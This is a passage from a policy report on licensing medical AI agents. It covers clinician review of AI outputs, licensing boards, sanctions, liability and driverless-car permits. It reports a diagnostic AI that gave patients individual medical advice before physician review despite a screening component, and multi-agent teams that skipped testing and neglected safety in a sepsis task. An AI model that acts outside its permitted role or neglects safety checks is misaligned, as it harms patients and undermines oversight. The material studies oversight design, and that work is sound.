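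These reviewers all had evidence of their own, such as the tissue on a slide or a patient in the room. A remote physician who reviews an agent's refill may see only what the agent collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the agent did not ask, the reviewer sees a record that looks complete but lacks that crucial fact. The review *For the record* makes a similar point about clinical notes, where clinicians can find omissions especially hard to spot because they have to notice what isn't there.

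Clinicians also vary greatly in how much they edit notes drafted by AI scribes, which are programs that listen to an appointment and write a clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data for 960 such notes, and physicians signed 14.9% of them without changing a word. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some unedited notes were probably fine. But in *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found errors in about a third of the drafts they examined from three scribes already in use, so a physician who changes almost nothing is probably signing some mistakes.

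### Reviewing a consultation before the patient gets the results

Google ran the experiment closest to advance approval of a diagnosing agent. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It had to take a history without giving individual medical advice, then draft a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same work under the same rules.

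Experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had conducted the interview. They could edit the note and the message, send the message, or ask for a follow-up appointment instead. They sent the AI's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Their reviews took about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study needed for a full text consultation. At that rate, a physician could serve about two-thirds more patients. That increase would be useful in a rural clinic, but an unsupervised agent could add far more capacity.

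Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Editing improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The AI had less room for improvement, since with review its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Some edits helped in other ways, such as by removing invented details or adding advice to seek more urgent care.

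Google was testing its own system, and Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who do not normally work this way. The study also revealed a gap in advance approval. In 10% of the AI's consultations, the system gave the patient individual medical advice during the interview, before any physician had seen the case and could block the advice. This happened even though a second AI component screened every message for such advice.

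Review can do more harm than good. For example, reviewers might catch 80% of the AI's errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions.

| AI errors per 100 cases | Errors reviewers fix | Errors reviewers add | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.36 |

The same reviewers remove most of the weaker system's errors but slightly increase the total with the better one. Review could still be worthwhile in that case, because the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. Refusing a safe refill usually means a phone call or an appointment for the patient, while approving a dangerous one can put the patient in the hospital.

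Trials of physicians working with AI suggest the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several, including a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only when it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. A regulator could check for this overlap by comparing the cases that the agent and its reviewers each get wrong when working separately.

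### Getting the agent to correct itself

A supervisor who notices an error still has to get it fixed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what AI systems did after making a first error partway through a clinical case. With no intervention, the error was gone by the next checkpoint in 24% of cases. Telling the system only that it was wrong did little good, as the error was then gone in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the source of the cases. A structured correction raised the figure to between 67% and 79%.

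A new potentially harmful problem followed in about 30% of corrected cases, compared with 16–25% after a bare rejection. Clinical annotators also judged that 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk. An approval screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would therefore be a weak safeguard for an agent that keeps working after a rejection. A better safeguard would let the clinician explain the problem and return the revised result for another review.

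### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Supervisors may become worse at spotting errors if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers. After clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%.

That drop is worrying, but the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. Spotting growths on a moving image is also a different skill from judging whether a refill is safe. Physicians who review an agent's refills might keep that judgment if they also see patients, but they have less opportunity to if reviewing refills is their whole job.

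*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. A licensing board could easily add these practices to the conditions for supervising an agent. They would reduce the labor the agent saves and become harder to arrange once agents did most of the routine work.

### What Utah's draft would count as review

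Utah's draft bill of November 24, 2026, sets a demanding standard for human review. As Nonalgorithmic explains, "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and to have the authority to change or reject it. Five kinds of sign-off do not count:

- spot-checking a share of the outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient already has it
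- certifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- letting the software act by default unless a clinician objects
- review by a clinician who is overloaded or rushed, or who lacks the facts needed to judge the case

These arrangements would still be legal in some cases, but a system that used them to act before a clinician decided would need a sandbox agreement. The rule against letting outputs proceed by default would exclude much of what the Cicero Institute's model bill calls supervised AI, because that bill requires only that a clinician be able to intervene.

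The exclusions mostly fit the evidence. Sampling and later review cannot stop the first instance of an error, and some clinicians change little in an AI scribe's draft before signing it. The requirement that reviewers have enough information may be the most important part of the definition, because the successful reviewers in the experiments generally had their own evidence. Applied strictly, this requirement could mean that a physician who sees only the patient's answers and pharmacy records is not meaningfully reviewing a refill for a drug that can damage the kidneys.

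But reviewers can meet all these conditions and still miss errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case, had other sources to consult and were completely free to ignore the AI. Google's reviewers could edit everything and reject any message, but they worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved. The definition describes a reviewer who has a fair chance to catch errors, so a state would need to test separately whether the reviewer catches them.

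Planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend, is one way to measure how well human reviewers catch them. A state could mix 20 prepared errors into a reviewer's normal work and require the reviewer to catch at least 16. Someone who catches 60% of errors would pass only about 5% of the time. A single test would be too harsh, though, because someone who catches 80% would fail it more than a third of the time.

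### Pay, volume and liability

A supervisor paid per case earns more per hour by reviewing each case faster. At an illustrative $1 per refill, a physician who spends a minute on each earns $60 an hour, and one who spends 15 seconds earns $240. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but makes careful review expensive for the company. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review costs $4, the full amount Doctronic charges.

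Rejecting an output usually takes more work than approving it, especially if the clinician has to write a useful correction. If the company employs the reviewers, it also has a commercial reason to prefer approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. In a refill pilot, an outside clinic could supply the reviewers and receive the same hourly fee whatever they decided.

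Even a reviewer with no financial stake can become less careful when there are many cases to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity identify "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Users who see many confirmation requests begin to approve them without scrutiny. The paper's alternatives include reviewing an agent's plan before it starts and having the agent flag actions that cannot be undone. For prescriptions, this could mean requiring advance approval only for drugs that can quickly do lasting harm. A cap on cases per reviewer, like Texas's cap on how many nurse practitioners one physician may supervise, would also help.

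Liability gives physicians a reason to be careful, but it may also encourage them to agree with the software. Under the Utah draft, the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overcome this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

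Jurors may be harder on physicians who disagree with AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Together, the draft and the experiment suggest that a physician will often be legally safer following the software, whether or not it is right.

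In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A license could likewise require supervisors to record their own decision before seeing the agent's. This would make it harder to approve by reflex, but it would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

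Holding supervisors responsible for decisions they never saw also makes little sense. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the principle that accountability requires both knowledge of a risk and the ability to control it. A physician who approves each refill has some of both, but one who checks a monthly sample has almost no control over the refills outside it. For those refills, the company that runs the agent is the better party to hold liable.

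### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

An operator may divide a job among several agents, with one interviewing the patient, another checking the records and a third writing the prescription. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can act less safely than a single agent built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but the data made it impossible to do both.

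Agents working alone tended to favor catching sepsis, while teams of one manager and eight programmers often gave more weight to cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 5 points or less with two weaker models. But on a news-recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model with a small gap on one task may have a larger one on another.

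Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they found it was missing patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent with the authority to change any part of the program. In ten consulting tasks, a similar arrangement also improved the ethical quality of proposals from teams using Claude Opus 4.1, which had shown a clear gap.

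All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps may differ in ordinary work. Still, a human supervisor who approves each agent's part separately could miss the same kind of failure. A license for a team of agents could require the operator to test the complete system and name one person with the authority to stop it.

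## Can licensing boards oversee and discipline AI agents?

Existing licensing boards are poorly suited to oversee AI agents. Practicing members of the profession control most boards, so a medical board would be ruling on its own members' competitors. Boards also have a weak record of removing dangerous practitioners. The Cicero Institute's model bill would exclude medical boards from this oversight, but it would let a few technology experts block new restrictions. Software is easier to discipline than a person in one respect, because a regulator can test whether a repair worked. But suspending an agent stops its work for every patient at once.

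### Who sits on the boards

In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States, not counting bodies that only certify or register people. The statutes require 1,515 of the boards, or 85%, to have a majority of members who currently practice an occupation the board licenses. She also read some boards' websites and minutes and found that practitioners had even more control than the statutes required, because seats for public members often stood empty and some rules barred those members from voting.

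In medicine, too, medical professionals dominate every board except Rhode Island's, according to *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025).

Professional associations often influence who sits on a licensing board. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022), a report for a legal group that campaigns against licensing rules, found that some state laws require the governor to choose members from a list the association has drawn up. Most members serve part-time and are paid little more than their expenses.

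### How boards use their powers

Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), based on nearly two hundred interviews and observation of boards at work, argues that boards strictly control entry to an occupation but are lenient with people already in it. One board was ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed practice as on one about quality or safety, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Part of that gap may exist because it is much easier to prove that someone has no license than that someone did bad work. But the harshest penalties also tended to come in cases that competitors had started.

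Medical boards handle more dangerous conduct, and Allensworth and Gallagher found them lenient too. They cite research showing that only about 2% of complaints against physicians lead to public discipline. Even a physician who has paid ten malpractice claims has only a one-in-three chance of being publicly disciplined.

Tennessee's board put one physician on probation after criminal charges for dealing prescription drugs. While on probation, he sold forged prescriptions for cash, which led to federal convictions. In 2019 the board reinstated his license with fewer restrictions than before. The member who led the deliberations judged that the physician had a good heart. That member was on his second day in the job and had received a two-hour orientation.

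To see whether this case was typical, Allensworth and Gallagher coded 264 Tennessee disciplinary cases from 2016 to 2020 and 218 British ones from 2019 and 2020. Tennessee stopped the doctor from practicing, at least temporarily, in 56% of cases, and Britain did so in 88%. An independent tribunal decides the British cases. Its panels usually have one lawyer, one doctor and one member of the public, and they follow published guidance on penalties.

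The comparison is limited because British officials settle less serious cases before they reach the tribunal, which makes the tribunal's penalties look harsher. Tennessee also took serious action against a larger share of its physicians. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that misconduct is more common there, but nobody has measured it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how boards treat doctors they have found at fault than of how well each system protects patients.

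Lenient discipline also affects where bad practitioners work. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from Allensworth's book, reports that one in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a record of serious discipline, eight times the rate among the state's doctors generally. Hospitals and insurers avoid disciplined doctors, who then work where employers have little choice. An AI company with a poor record might likewise end up selling to rural clinics that cannot recruit anyone, the places that licensing AI is supposed to help.

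### The North Carolina dental case

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a board that had used its authority against its members' competitors. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), the state's dentists elected six of the board's eight members. Dentists there began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most board members earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

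Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime, although state law did not specify that whitening was dentistry. The board also suggested that mall operators consider expelling whitening kiosks, and the dentists' competitors left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unfair competition. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency. The Court disagreed, 6–3, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if it is carrying out a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market. No such supervisor had reviewed the letters.

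If a medical board sent similar letters to companies whose AI agents renew prescriptions, it would have a somewhat better case than the dentists did, because states clearly reserve prescribing for licensed people. But practicing physicians control the board, and some earn money from visits that automated renewals would replace, so it would still need active state supervision to be immune from antitrust liability. It could ask a court to stop the companies, or have a state official who isn't a physician approve each order. Utah already keeps the decision with state officials, who refused when the medical board asked them to suspend Doctronic's pilot.

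A board that loses immunity can still argue that its restriction was reasonable, and that argument would depend heavily on evidence about safety. The Commission had found plenty of evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe, but no comparable evidence exists yet for unsupervised AI prescribing.

The ruling also addresses only half of what Allensworth criticizes, because companies that a board shuts out can use antitrust law against it, but patients whose doctors kept their licenses after serious misconduct cannot.

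### What practitioners contribute

Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, defended boards run by practitioners. States have staffed their medical and dental boards with practitioners since creating them, and Alito thought it reasonable to believe that practitioners are best able to regulate a technical profession. A dental board of accountants would favor dentists less but know little about dentistry. Alito also pointed out that an industry can gain influence over an agency in many ways, so counting the practitioners on a board is a crude test for capture.

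Boards are also cheap to run, because their members are nearly volunteers and license fees pay for most of the work. Members know local conditions, too. A rural physician, for example, would see the problem with an agent that tells patients to get a blood test within two days when the nearest laboratory is three hours away.

It is also unclear how much difference public members make. Allensworth and Gallagher cite the only study of whether boards with more public members discipline more often, which found no strong effect. They argue that the study could not show what a board would do if practitioners didn't dominate it, because until recently they dominated every medical board.

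These advantages are smaller when the board is regulating software. Few physicians know how to tell whether an update has changed an agent's decisions, even though they know when a refill is dangerous. The Cato Institute's review of *The Licensing Racket* quotes Allensworth's view that full-time state employees have the regulatory expertise, ability to analyze data, and time that board members lack. Overseeing an agent that handles thousands of cases a week would require all three.

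Boards also have little practice with the cases AI agents would produce, nearly all of which would concern the agent's competence or the company's honesty about it. Much of the boards' work concerns crimes, addiction and sexual misconduct, and cases about competence are rare. Members of medical boards told researchers that they had no agreed, objective standard for judging competence.

### The board in the Cicero Institute's bill

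The Cicero Institute's bill presents its governance rules as a protection against professional turf wars. In the August 2026 version, the governor appoints a nine-member advisory board: four licensed healthcare providers, one member of the public and four at-large members, who must have expertise in a field such as AI, health technology, ethics, patient safety or regulatory affairs. The Division Director, a state official, decides on licenses and discipline.

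However, the Director needs approval from two-thirds of the board to adopt a general rule or benchmark that materially narrows what licensed AI services may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The Director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The Director can loosen a rule without a board vote.

A restriction would need two-thirds of the board, or six of nine votes, so the four healthcare providers and the public member could not pass one without a member at large. The January version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, had the same effect. It created an eleven-member board that issued licenses and imposed discipline itself. A restriction needed eight votes, and only seven members were not at large.

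The governor's appointments would determine whether AI companies capture this board. The governor could appoint four patient-safety researchers, who would be a useful check on physicians who wanted to keep out competitors, or four AI company executives, who could block every new restriction on their industry. The bill allows either because it has no conflict-of-interest rule for board members, although a state's general ethics laws might apply. The governor may also remove any member at any time without giving a reason.

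The bill therefore does much more to prevent capture by physicians than by AI companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of version 2.1, which the institute posted in September. The bill states that oversight should not serve the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions, but its voting rule, damages cap and insurance provisions serve the economic interests of AI companies.

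The Director could still suspend one company or limit its provisional license without a vote, because the two-thirds rule covers only general rules. Giving a state official the final decision also fits the North Carolina ruling, as long as that official has no stake in the market. But no other licensing board, such as the medical board, could impose rules or discipline that restrict the lawful use of a licensed AI service, even if the Director was too lenient.

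The Director could be lenient to protect the agency's income, since fees from licensed companies are meant to replace any startup funding from the legislature under the bill. If five AI companies paid equal fees, revoking one license would cut that income by a fifth, whereas a medical board loses only a tiny part of its income when it revokes one physician's license.

A state could make the arrangement more balanced by barring anyone with a financial interest in an AI company or a competing medical practice from voting. It could also require the same majority to loosen a rule as to tighten one.

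### What sanctions do to a person and to software

Allensworth and Gallagher argue that discipline should protect the public, and that the right sanction depends on whether the person can practice safely. A reprimand is enough for someone who is safe now. Probation suits someone who is safe only under certain conditions, and suspension suits someone who isn't safe yet but could become so. Revocation is for someone the board has little reason ever to trust again.

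Sanctions also deter misconduct. With software, they can deter only the company that operates it.

| Sanction | What it does to a clinician | What it does to an AI agent or its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | Warns the clinician and damages a reputation | Changes nothing in the model, but may cost the operator customers |
| Fine | Takes away the gain from misconduct | Affects only the operator, and only if it is large enough |
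| Probation | Allows practice with monitoring, training or limits | Allows use with advance review, retesting or a shorter drug list |
| Suspension | Stops practice until the problem is fixed | Stops every copy until a repaired version passes |
| Revocation | Ends the right to practice | Closes the operator's service, though the same model may run elsewhere |

A fine has to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose an operator saves 50 cents on each of a million renewals by skipping a safety check, and regulators would detect this only one time in ten. The operator gains $500,000, so any fine below $5 million would leave skipping the check profitable on average. The Cicero bill leaves the maximum civil penalty blank for each state to fill in.

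Probation may work better for software than for people. A board that orders a physician to take a prescribing course can confirm that the physician attended, but not that their habits changed. But a regulator can run a repaired agent on the cases it got wrong, and test it on thousands of others to see whether the repair caused new errors.

Revocation makes sense when an operator has been dishonest, for example by hiding injuries or giving the regulator a different version of its agent from the one patients used. Retesting cannot fix this, because a better model would not make the company's next report more trustworthy. The Cicero bill would not clearly keep the owners of a company that lost its license from returning to the market. It does not expressly bar them from applying again through a new company, and its background checks on owners cover crimes.

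Regulators could also look for misconduct without waiting for complaints. Patients who get the drug they wanted seldom complain, even if they should not have received it. The Cicero bill lets the Director run statistical audits of an agent's referrals and prescriptions. If the agent recommends its company's affiliates significantly more often than the regional average, the bill presumes that it is steering patients unlawfully unless the company justifies the referrals, for example by showing that the affiliate was cheaper or more convenient. That may be easy for a company that owns both services.

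A sanction in one state may not follow a company to another. The Practice describes a neurosurgeon who lost his Wisconsin license after a patient's death but still had one in Montana, which he used to get a job at a veterans' hospital in Iowa. A national data bank records such discipline, but only three boards pay the extra $2 per license holder for automatic alerts. The Cicero bill denies automatic recognition to a company that faces discipline in another state, but it does not cover other companies that use the same faulty model. To find those companies, regulators would need a shared record of which models each licensed agent uses.

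### Stopping every copy at once

The speed of a board's discipline matters more when the licensee is software. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a journalist's finding that Florida's medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case. In that time, a clinician who renews 1,000 prescriptions a year would renew about 1,200, while an agent that renews a million a year would renew nearly 1.2 million.

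Most boards can suspend a license in an emergency and hold the full hearing later. The Cicero bill has no such provision, so the Director would have to rely on the state's general administrative law.

But an immediate suspension can also hurt patients. Suppose an agent renews 20,000 prescriptions a week, and a new flaw seriously injures one extra patient in 10,000, or two a week. Suppose suspending the agent would leave 2% of its patients without their medicine, and one in 100 of those would be seriously injured as a result.

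| Invented figures for one week | Serious injuries |
|---|---|
| Agent keeps running with the flaw | 2 |
| Agent stops and 2% of patients go without medicine | 4 |
| Agent stops, with backup care for all but 0.5% | 1 |

Suspension is the safer choice here only if the state has arranged backup care. When a board suspends one nurse practitioner, colleagues can usually take on the patients, but nobody could take over 20,000 renewals a week on short notice. The problem would be worse if clinics no longer employed people to do the work.

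The Cicero bill requires a continuity plan for insolvency, revocation and withdrawal from the market, but does not mention suspension. The plan must cover patients' data but need not cover their treatment. A state could require each operator to have a backup contract with clinicians or with a second company that uses a different model, since a backup with the same flaw would be useless.

A regulator could often restrict an agent without shutting it down entirely. It could order the operator to return to the previous version, stop renewals for one group of drugs, or have a physician approve each renewal again. Licenses for specific functions would make this easier. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October framework defines AI licensure as authorization "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", which is a function-specific license.

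### Who pays when a patient is hurt

Discipline protects future patients but does not compensate injured ones, who have to rely on liability law. The proposals divide responsibility in different ways.

| Proposal | Operator or health system | Developer | Supervising professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Liable for restricted licenses and riskier functions | Liable for lower-risk functions the system performs more independently | Shares liability with the institution |
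| Cicero Institute | Liable as a healthcare provider | No specific rule | Medical director not automatically liable |
| Utah draft | Liable as a provider if it controls the system | Liable as a provider if it controls the system | Presumed careful if the error was not reasonably visible |
| AMA | Answers for where and how it uses the system | Answers for design and construction | Answers for judgments it was possible to exercise meaningfully |

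The AMA's version, from an October 2026 brief that Nonalgorithmic summarizes, assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. This is a sensible way to encourage care because whoever could have avoided the injury bears the cost. But it could be hard on patients if courts required them to prove each party's share of responsibility.

Suppose a patient loses $1 million, and a court finds the operator 60% responsible, the developer 30% and the physician 10%. If each pays only its own share and the operator is bankrupt, the patient receives $400,000. Under the Utah draft, the patient could recover the full amount from any controller able to pay. That protects the patient much better, but a developer that had to cover other companies' mistakes might charge more or refuse to supply small medical startups.

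Nonalgorithmic objects that the Cicero bill licenses a company while shielding its medical director, the only physician involved. A board can ask a physician to explain a decision, but under the bill software makes the decision and the company can only pay a fine or lose its license. The objection is partly right, because companies do not feel shame and executives may treat fines as a business expense. But the Director could demand the company's records and witnesses, and a medical director who never saw a case had no chance to prevent the error. The bill also protects the medical director only from automatic liability for the agent's outputs, so a patient could presumably still sue one who carelessly approved a dangerous safety protocol.

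The bill's cap on damages for pain and similar losses is harder to defend. It does not limit compensation for lost wages, so it would cut a retired patient's claim by a larger share than a working person's. It would also protect the companies with the least evidence of safety.

### What insurance adds

Insurance makes it more likely that a company can pay what it owes. The Cicero bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of adequate malpractice coverage. Those amounts might suit one physician. But in the earlier example, an agent handling a million renewals a year was still worth licensing if it caused 25 serious injuries at $1 million each, and this policy would pay for only three of them. The August version of the bill requires coverage to reflect the number of patient encounters but keeps the example from the January version.

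The bill also requires "tail coverage", which pays for claims made after a policy ends. The coverage must last a year longer than the state's deadline for malpractice suits. This matters for startups, which may close before a patient discovers an injury.

Insurers could do some of the regulator's work. Their own money is at risk, so they have reason to inspect an agent's records and charge more to insure a dangerous agent. An insurer could also force a company out of the market by canceling its policy, because the license requires insurance. Patients would then face the same interruption as in a suspension, even though no public official had decided it was necessary.

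Insurers will have difficulty pricing the risk at first. They set malpractice premiums using many years of claims against many physicians, whose mistakes are mostly independent. AI agents have almost no claims history, and one faulty update could injure hundreds of patients in a week. Insurers may respond with high premiums, low limits or exclusions for failures that affect many patients at once. A state that requires insurance should therefore check that the policy covers such failures, which are the most likely to bankrupt the operator.

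## How have other fields authorized or barred machines that act alone?

Regulators have let machines act alone in driving and in screening for eye disease, and England's solicitors' regulator has authorized a law firm that does most of its work with AI. In each case, the regulator gave a company permission to do a narrow job. But seven American states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026.

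### California's three driverless permits

A person in California gets a driver's license by passing a written test and a short drive with an examiner. A company that wants to run driverless cars there must get three permits in turn from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first lets it test cars with a safety driver at the wheel, the second lets it test them without one, and the third, a deployment permit, lets it offer the cars to the public. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permission to test with a driver, six that have received permission to test without one, and three that have received a driverless deployment permit.

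California rules adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For cars, 50,000 miles is a weak test of safety. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's estimate, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 15% chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash. In the first phase, the safety driver would also prevent some crashes.

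California's DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department approves an application only if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. Unlike the Cicero Institute's model bill, the rules do not automatically approve an application when the department is slow. An application that stays incomplete expires after a year.

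Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). When Waymo expanded its territory and added a new vehicle, the DMV approved the change and the commission then approved an updated passenger safety plan, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Similarly, a surgeon needs permission from both a state and a hospital.

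### A scope of practice for cars

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed or permitted to operate. It serves the same purpose as a nurse practitioner's scope of practice but is enforced differently. Nothing physically stops a nurse practitioner in Texas from writing a prescription outside the permitted list, so the state relies on pharmacists and the threat of discipline. California requires the company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain. This protects people only if the car can detect when it has reached the domain's limits.

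A company needs new approval from the DMV to add a type of road or a geographic area, change its operating hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It must submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not among the changes that need approval. The company must make the updates that safety requires, but it largely validates them itself. It could therefore need approval to run the same car an hour later at night, but not to make a major change to the car's driving software. The department can immediately suspend a company that deploys undisclosed autonomous functions, but an update can change a car's behavior without adding a function.

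The permit also does not expire. The academic proposals for medical AI would require periodic renewal, whereas California relies on continuous reporting of collisions, system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. Each car must also save its sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. This is much better information than Utah gets about patients whose prescriptions an AI system renewed, because a car usually registers a crash when it happens.

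### Waymo's freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

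The California DMV's order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so the state has in effect returned the company's freeway driving to the first stage. The cars kept operating on surface streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week nationwide. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply.

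The DMV acted six days after the first incident, whereas Florida's medical board has averaged more than a year per case. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees, which makes the process fast but not very independent.

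Despite these incidents, Waymo has a strong safety record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, and Waymo's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis raises the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

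An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The difference varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). This variation is a good reason to grant permission one area at a time.

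However, the record does not show that the DMV was wrong, because the human benchmark in Waymo's analysis excludes freeways. The cars also did not hit anyone in the construction closure, so crash statistics would not include the incident. A car driving among road workers can kill someone even if the first dozen do not. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes conclusions from earlier driving less certain.

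The incidents also illustrate two problems with licensing software. First, three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as expected of copies that share software. Second, an earlier repair had not worked. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and began restoring service in late July. Testing a repair helps only if the test includes enough of the situations that caused the failure.

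The ban also has a drawback, since some passengers will take human-driven cars on the freeway instead. Waymo's published comparison does not show whether those passengers will be safer. The state has not set a date for lifting the ban, and Waymo must first show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

California also halted Cruise's entire driverless service in October 2023 by suspending its permits. A car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, a problem that a narrower operating domain would not have solved.

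### Britain's separate maker and operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, though one company may fill both. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. When the vehicle has no human in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. The act also provides for vehicles to take what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test", and its safety standard refers to careful and competent human drivers.

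Responsibility for medical AI could be divided the same way. A developer could answer for whether its model gives sound advice, and a clinic for whether patients who need a physician reach one. Cicero's bill, by contrast, licenses only the operator.

### An AI system that diagnoses eye disease

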